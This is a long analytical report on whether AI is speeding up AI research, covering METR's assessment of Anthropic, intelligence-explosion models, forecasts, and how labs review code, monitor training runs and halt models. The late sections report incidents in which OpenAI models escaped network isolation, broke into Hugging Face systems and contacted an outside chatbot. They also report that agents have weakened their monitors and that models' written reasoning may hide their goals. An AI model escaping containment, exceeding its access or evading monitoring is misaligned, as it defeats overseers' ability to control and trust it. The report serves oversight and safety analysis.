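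Time horizons offer a rough check on whether the field has accelerated a second time. Their long-run doubling time was about seven months. Growth 40% faster would cut that to five months, and METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is another 1.4 times as fast. METR's estimate with all developers included is also 1.4 times. The match may be a coincidence, because METR has changed its tasks and the seven-month figure already includes some of the faster period. But both figures suggest that recent acceleration has been smaller across the field than at Anthropic.

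### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR was confident in ruling out one other cause, faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists this conclusion among the main findings. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so that growth is part of the old trend. Compute could explain the new trend only if it had begun to grow faster, and METR had the internal figures to check this.

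Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Both accounts could be true of different teams. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, even though they could see far more than outsiders.

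METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to become much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, so a high answer doesn't contradict METR's estimate. But the polls are no more reliable than earlier surveys, which showed that people judge their own speed badly.

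None of this evidence supports a figure close to 80%. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, and she writes that its reasons for crediting AI have been redacted. The public therefore has only METR's conclusion, one cause that has been ruled out, and some interviews that support different conclusions.

The change in the causes of the acceleration is also puzzling. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration a year later. That fits the growth in Anthropic's use of agents. When the acceleration began, its engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as in 2024, and by mid-2026 they were merging 8 times as much. But if AI's contribution grew that much while the other factors stayed the same, progress should have kept getting faster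 during the year.

METR's fit instead uses a single faster rate for the whole year. Perhaps the other factors faded as AI's contribution grew. Cotra says something similar, that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration and that AI is mostly sustaining it. Or the rate may have risen during the year, but too little to detect with so few models. The difference matters for forecasts, because an acceleration that AI is still increasing would lead to much faster progress than one that has levelled off.

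### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

METR considered the survey of 16 employees weak, and objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a survey that small. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. METR would probably have disagreed with the report based on its evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

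METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer more detailed answer options and publish other measures that might reveal an acceleration earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a best estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure might be higher. Brinsa reports that METR used data from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR argued that calling this about two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

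METR is right about this. An estimate that could easily be off by a third is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2, which its safety policy uses as a threshold. In Anthropic's defense, its best guess was below 2, and it thought even that was probably too high. But it shared both the estimate and its doubts with METR, and told the public only that the figure was below 2.

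The August report and METR's assessment may also measure slightly different things. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's main estimate compares the rate of capability progress with the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. METR's central guesses imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is compatible with Anthropic's "not yet". However, the indicator that gave 1.97 came from Anthropic's own report, which makes it harder to read the company's public wording generously.

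In both of its reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though in the second it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. In the first, METR said Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion. In August the company had much better evidence, but the public didn't learn how uncertain Anthropic was until METR published its second review almost three months later.

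## Would a doubled rate of progress keep accelerating?

The doubling at Anthropic could be a steady gain, like that from a better tool, or the start of an acceleration in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Better models get more research done, but research becomes harder as people use up the easiest ideas. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty.

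On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra set out an influential argument that a doubled rate of progress might keep accelerating. She first works out how much AI must already be speeding up researchers if the overall rate of progress has doubled.

### From twice the progress to ten times the research

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its training method. A method that needs half as much compute for the same result therefore helps as much as doubling the number of chips.

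Faster research improves the methods, but it doesn't make Anthropic's supply of chips grow any faster. So if total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. If methods used to account for a share f of all progress, they now have to improve

1 + 1/f

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if f is one half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

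Researchers need experiment compute as well, to find out which of their ideas work. Cotra combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas model, the type of formula that Kwa used to estimate the value of extra code:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

Here R is how fast methods improve, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, each as a multiple of what it would have been on the old trend. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so a is one half and R is the square root of L × C. If experiment compute stays on trend, C is 1, and researchers who work four times as fast improve methods only twice as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

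For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must therefore speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips at a fairly steady rate. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, but hiring hasn't sped up to match, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra thinks labour may need to be about 10 times as fast after several months of this, though she calls the number very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal Slack polls, but those polls are too unreliable to add much support.

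A tenfold speed-up means that every researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and coding each day. This is worth much more than making the team ten times larger. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same result by hiring any number of people.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, AI could reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, within a year. She expects researchers to speed up further as models improve. Linch describes the same possibility as a doubling this year followed by a fourfold speed-up, then an eightfold one.

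Suppose the rate of progress has doubled, and doubles again each time models improve by as much as they used to in two years. The first such improvement would take a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. However many there were, they would take less than two years in total.

For this to happen, each gain in capability must speed up research enough to outweigh its growing difficulty, and a chip shortage must not hold the process back. Models that become excellent at AI research must also become excellent at everything else. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and Häggström (2026) takes this in *Crunch time is now more than ever* as an acknowledgement that it is oversimplified.

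The published data don't show compounding so far. In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner (2026) quotes METR's finding that growth could be accelerating continuously, but that Anthropic's capability index gives no clear evidence of this. METR added that evidence Anthropic redacted made continuous acceleration more plausible.

A much better tool would produce a faster but steady rate. Zinner also points out that researchers can keep getting more productive with the same version of Claude as they learn to use it. One Anthropic researcher thought their lab was only beginning to switch over fully. Rising productivity is therefore weak evidence of compounding unless it comes from better models that resulted from the earlier rise in productivity.

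### When progress can sustain itself

Economists' standard condition for such a loop to accelerate without more chips is that each doubling of software quality enables more research than the next doubling requires.

One way to express this is with a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

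2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is exactly 1, they all take equally long, and below 1 they get slower.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It concludes that r is probably above 1, and that the first fully automated AI researchers could then produce far more advanced systems within months. Forethought's later modelling that year used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

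The range is enormous in practice. The table shows what it implies if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Effort for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long | 32 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 0.61 times as long | 25 days |

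With r at 3.6, the theory does predict that development would shrink to hours. The fourteenth doubling would begin about 15 months after the first and take less than 8 hours. But by then the software would have to be more than 8,000 times as efficient as at the start, and the formula assumes that the company can use each improvement immediately.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines that assumption. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, which is the time it takes to go around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord argues that economic models have neglected this possibility. If every round includes weeks of pretraining, progress could speed up a great deal but not without limit.

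The table also leaves out experiment compute. With a at one half and a fixed number of chips, twice as many AI researchers produce only 1.41 times as much research. If r is 1.2, the next doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last one, so it takes about 26% longer. Without the compute limit, it would take 11% less time. With the limit, progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because more efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Even so, whether progress accelerates at the median r depends on how much compute limits research.

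### A year of progress in eight hours

The same model gives a rough idea of what "from years to hours" would require. Fitting a year's improvement in methods into 8 hours, for example, would require methods to improve about 1,100 times as fast, since a year has 8,760 hours. If experiment compute stayed fixed, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or about 1.2 million times.

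Cotra estimates the current speed-up at 10. Using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, instead of 0.5, lowers the requirement to roughly 340,000. Neither figure allows for ideas getting harder to find.

The requirement is so large because 8 hours of chip time is about 1/1,100 of a year's supply, so each chip-hour would have to yield 1,100 times as much progress as it does now. A company could get the same result with 1,100 times as much labour and 1,100 times as many chips, but nobody has that many chips. The Cobb-Douglas model may understate the requirement, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Nobody knows whether the formula holds at such extremes.

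### Did more experiment compute help?

Cotra's derivation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is very unlikely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips, since otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested.

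This makes a large difference to Cotra's estimate. If experiment compute rose to twice its trend, the labour speed-up needed to double progress would fall by half, from between 4 and 9 to between 2 and 4.5. With Redwood Research's formula, twice the experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast:

2/3 × 2^0.45 + 1/3 = 1.24

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra compute is included. METR guessed about 80%.

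Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's figures either and saw much less than METR did, so this is an argument about what the company probably did. The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit, since Anthropic might have added the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for the future, because a company can move chips from other work to research only until there are none left to move. After that, its experiment compute grows no faster than its chip supply.

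Tadepalli also doubts that labour has sped up as much as Cotra's derivation requires. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI models. He suspects that the company's staff would disagree if asked.

OpenAI's survey did ask about such a trade. The median respondent would give up either 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts both answers into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

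This is a useful check on the Slack polls, but it underestimates the total effect of AI. GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, was already capable, so the question measures only what later models added. The question is also about OpenAI, which may gain less from AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.3.

Google DeepMind's recent progress also counts against the idea that AI's help now decides which company leads. Tadepalli writes that DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic, yet its public models went from far behind to roughly level in six months. If progress were compounding at Anthropic, its lead should have grown. But Anthropic's unreleased models may still be well ahead, and DeepMind may have caught up through more computing power or a few good ideas.

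### A much lower estimate from April

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on Mythos Preview, had earlier estimated a much smaller effect from AI. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the situation at the start of April, he guessed that AI raised the productivity of engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. He thought this made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

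The effect shrinks for the reasons in Cotra's derivation, taken in the opposite direction, and because engineering is only part of research labour.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 is an estimate of what the Redwood Research essay calls serial labour acceleration. He thinks that if people were asked how much longer their current work would take without AI, they might say 3 to 20 times longer.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's guesses imply an AI speed-up of 1.7 times by November, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 1.15 to 1.2 in April. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September.

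In Redwood Research's formula, a speed-up of 1.15 corresponds to researchers working about 1.45 times as fast, and a speed-up of 1.7 to about 3.7 times as fast. Researcher uplift would therefore have had to grow about 2.5-fold in seven months, which is fast but possible. In METR's pilot, replacing Opus 4.6 with a model only four months newer produced the 1.8-fold gain, though on the kind of task at which AI has improved most. Greenblatt's estimate may also have been too low, or METR's too high. Greenblatt wrote his before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and later revised his views.

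### Naam's case against an explosion

The most detailed sceptical argument predates METR's assessment. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026), a technology writer, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but doubts that progress would keep accelerating even if AI research were fully automated.

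His estimate is easier to understand as a chain of improvements. Suppose that an improvement of size 1 makes AI better at research and so leads to a further improvement of size s, which leads to another of size s², and so on. If s is below 1, the total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

The loop sustains itself only if s reaches 1. Naam's estimate that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger puts s at 0.1 to 0.2, which adds 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway. On this rough reading, METR's implied speed-up of 1.7 requires an s of about 0.4, two to four times Naam's estimate but still less than half the level at which the loop sustains itself. The real value could be higher, because this year's models haven't yet had their full effect on the next ones.

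Naam argues that keeping progress at its current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra accepts much the same mechanism, so her estimate rises from between 4 and 9 to about 10. They disagree about whether AI will help enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

Zinner describes a case at Anthropic in which AI helped solve a problem that its own use had created. Between May and September 2026, the company went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day to more than 30,000, and its system for storing and merging code could no longer handle the load. Claude helped seven engineers build a replacement. This was a real feedback loop, but much of its benefit went into removing a bottleneck that hadn't existed in May.

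Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and thought OpenAI's data showed how weak the loop was. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is the best evidence against this view. But a single doubling in the rate of progress is not runaway acceleration, and the acceleration looks smaller for the field as a whole.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's result means for an explosion with the amount of compute held fixed. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three links and has changed his mind about each by a different amount:

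- More capable models supply more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because models gained only about two years' worth of progress at the old rate while the labour they supplied grew enormously.
- More labour produces more research, even without extra chips. He considers this link only slightly stronger. METR's result counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
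- More research produces more capable models. This link also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than before.

Doubting that AI caused the acceleration is not enough reason to dismiss all three. Davidson points out that progress did speed up. He reasons that unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster, which is Tadepalli's explanation, either AI supplied more labour or research paid off better than expected. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but that it "could still go either way".

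Another problem is that some methods help only at large scale. If companies can no longer increase training compute, they may stop discovering such methods, and past progress would overstate what they could achieve with a fixed number of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson argues that the overstatement is probably small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and that training compute doesn't grow enough in that time to change the result much. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

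Others reply to the sceptics by pointing to mathematics. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he revised his view after watching AI's progress on problems with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Linch similarly takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI research is closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to running a business. That may be true of training code and much experimental work, but less so of tasks that call for judgement, such as designing evaluations.

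### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of an intelligence explosion, moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

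They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
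| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't count any further acceleration from automation, yet they still give dates in 2027 or 2028. A superhuman researcher could therefore arrive soon even if the rate of progress stays where it is. Linch similarly estimates that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 if the doubling was a one-time jump.

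The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them extend short trends, most of them at Anthropic, and the full model's result depends directly on METR's estimate. If AI had made progress only 1.3 times as fast, rather than 1.7, several of the dates would all move later. The full model had also predicted the speed-up badly. In August, even its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence is a reasonable repair, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong, and the group hasn't reached a firm conclusion about that. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

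Tadepalli accepts METR's result as evidence about automating AI research, but not about what comes afterwards. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from medicine, business or engineering before it can surpass experts in those fields, and faster coding doesn't speed up collecting that data. The AI Futures Project treats surpassing those experts as one more research milestone.

The sceptics' dates can be more than a decade later. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November, has a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). But Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both told Patel that the difference between those probabilities wasn't large, and that either was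 high enough for society to need a serious plan.

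## Human review and testing inside AI companies

If AI research keeps speeding up, the people who check it will have less time for each decision, unless companies delay the work to give them time. People can still notice or stop a problem at five points in the development cycle. AI now does part of the work at each point, and companies have published little about how long people take to do the rest.

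| Point in the cycle | What AI does | What people do | Published time for the human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Suggests experiments and next steps | Choose the problem and the measure of success | None |
| Reviewing code | Looks for bugs in each change | Approve the riskier changes | None |
| Watching training | Monitors the model and raises alerts | Judge the alerts and order a stop | Up to 30 minutes per alert at OpenAI |
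| Testing | Runs tests and attacks the model's safeguards | Repair tests and check suspicious results | Most of the one to two weeks that a METR evaluation takes |
| Approving wider use | Helps prepare the evidence | Decide whether staff or customers may use the model | None |

People have kept more control over setting goals than over any other part of the work. Anthropic writes that its engineers still give Claude the goal but no longer need to supply the method. A badly chosen goal is hard to catch later, because a code reviewer can check only whether the program does what the engineer asked.

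Faster machines do little to shorten testing when people do most of the work. Even if the runs were instant, METR's evaluation would be only about a day shorter.

### How Anthropic reviews code

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) said that code review "has become a bottleneck". Its engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier. Customers had the same problem, and said that reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them carefully.

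Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer that uses several agents to look for bugs in parallel. The agents then check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic began using the tool. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, a bug the engineer said they wouldn't have caught.

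Engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. The best evidence on that is a test Anthropic reported in June, which ran the reviewer on old code changes. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had got past all the checks Anthropic had at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

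More thorough automated review also finds more bugs. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Anthropic's Cat Wu said her team plotted the number of bugs found against the number of agents and the depth of the review, and chose the most thorough version.

In March, approving a change was "still a human call" that the tool couldn't make. By October, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer required a person to approve every change to its own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts changes by risk into those that need approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author.

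Automatic checks make up for the missing human reviewers. Claude tests the change, and a second agent reads it without seeing the first agent's work. Further agents look for bugs and security flaws, and any unresolved finding blocks the change. Anthropic's staff then use the new version before customers do, and engineers can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice as many changes and a 40% lower share, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). But each change was less likely to be reversed, which is evidence against the fear that code necessarily gets worse when people read less of it. However, people reverse only the mistakes they notice. Users complain when Claude Code breaks, but a mistake in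 research code may just produce a wrong result.

Review also helps engineers understand their colleagues' code, and an automated reviewer doesn't replace that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anyone who approves such a change the next morning has to trust most of what happened in those rounds.

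### Review time when code output rises eightfold

An invented example shows how an eightfold rise in code per engineer, like Anthropic's, would affect review if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

*A practical guide to risk-based code review*, from Cortex, a company that sells software to engineering teams, cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers there caught far fewer defects when they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting or went faster than roughly 500 lines an hour. Suppose each engineer used to write 250 lines a day and review 250 lines by a colleague. At 500 lines an hour, the daily review takes half an hour. With eight times as much code, it takes four hours and at least five sittings.

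If engineers can spare only one hour a day for review, the company has three choices:

| Choice | Human review per day | Lines merged per engineer per day | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.5 hours | 250 | Everything |
| Slow down | 1 hour | 500 | Everything |
| Sample | 1 hour | 2,000 | A random quarter |
| Delegate | 1 hour | 2,000 | The riskiest quarter, while AI reads everything |

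Slowing down keeps the old standard of review but cuts the gain in output from eightfold to twofold. Reviewing only a sample keeps the full gain, but three-quarters of the flaws are in code that no reviewer reads. Anthropic has chosen to delegate review to AI, and the safety of this depends on how many flaws the AI finds and whether the classifier picks the right changes for people to read. Engineers can also read everything four times as fast. This appears to meet the old standard, but it is much faster than the speed at which reviewers at Cisco were effective.

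Anthropic's June test gives a rough idea of how good an AI reviewer has to be. If each line of code is as likely to cause an incident as before, eight times as much code causes eight times as many incidents. A reviewer that prevents a third of them still leaves 5.3 times as many as before. To keep incidents at the old level, it would have to prevent seven out of eight, and more if people also read less of the code. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Claude has improved since June and much of the extra code is in minor tools that can't cause an incident. But it shows that a reviewer can prevent many incidents and still not come close to keeping up with the growth in code.

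Anthropic now makes too many code changes for people to read them all. Anthropic (2026) reports more than 30,000 changes a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 625 people eight hours a day. That volume seems to have been a peak. A chart in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), adapted from the company's own, shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and 30,401 on the 9th.

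Anthropic now says its main bottleneck is the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code. As Amdahl's law predicts, once AI systems took over most of the writing and reading of code, another part of the process began to limit the overall speed.

### Can AI check AI?

The main argument for AI reviewers is that they can keep up as the amount of code grows. A company can run thousands of reviews at once without any drop in care. Anthropic charged customers an average of $15 to $25 per review in March. At that price, 30,000 daily reviews would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day, though Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower and small changes need less work.

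The main argument against AI reviewers is that they may share the errors of the AI whose work they review. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each overlook 20% of possible bugs. If their misses are independent, only 4% of bugs get past both, but if they overlook the same bugs, 20% do and the review adds nothing. Having an agent review a change without seeing the first agent's work on it stops the reviewer from just accepting the author's reasoning, but can't remove blind spots that come from their shared training.

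It is unknown how much Claude's blind spots as a reviewer overlap with its blind spots as a coder. Anthropic could measure this by planting known bugs in code written by Claude and code written by people, then comparing how many the reviewer finds in each. Using another company's model as the reviewer would probably reduce the overlap. Tests that run the code would probably help too, because they can catch crashes that the reviewer misses.

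Companies can also let changes through without human approval by accident. Anthropic warns in a course that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs. It advises companies to require approval from named people and to keep those people's login details away from agents.

### Watching a training run and stopping it

Nobody can read everything a model does in training, so people rely on automated monitoring to flag what they should review. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports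 that an internal service the models were misusing failed on 4 July. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the new system works:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass on anything suspicious.
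2. AI investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.
3. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up the activity.
4. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If a company with a fixed number of chips monitored all model activity this way, it could run about 17% less of that activity (1 − 1/1.2). The reduction is modest, but the monitoring uses computing power that researchers want for experiments.

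The investigators' evidence is also imperfect because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, according to research by Anthropic and others (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

On 20 September, an agent training on a search task exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In July, detection had taken about a day. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it within half an hour of the alert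 unless they could rule out a problem.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocking. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. The eleven-day pause was short compared with a development cycle of many months. But OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming training of the model involved, and that could take much more time than the pause did.

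To stop runs faster, OpenAI built a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models also stop.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop the job. In the September incident, someone who ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert could have ended the run after about 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection. An agent that takes one action a second would take more than 1,000 actions in that time. Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, so the alert may also come late or not at all.

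### Moving a model to staff and customers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has to review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating its models, because it doesn't think alignment methods alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, to find weak points. Most of this isolation ends when staff start using a model in their work, since the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before giving a model this access, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions, how easy its behaviour is to monitor, and what it does when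 given records of real coding sessions.

Public release requires more safety tests and automated attacks and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. OpenAI also reviews the alerts raised while staff used the model, so that period has to last long enough to produce useful evidence. If a company cut it to a few hours to release a model sooner, rare problems would probably not show up in time.

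The company's management makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes making structured safety documents a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to foresee. Faster progress makes the goal harder to reach, since evidence about one model goes out of date sooner.

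### Outside checks

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as before, took eleven weeks. By Willison's count, Anthropic released Claude models on nine dates between 5 February and 1 September 2026, an average of one every 26 days. The longest gap between these dates was seven weeks, too short for an assessment like METR's. Such an assessment would fit between the company's biggest releases, such as Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which were five months apart.

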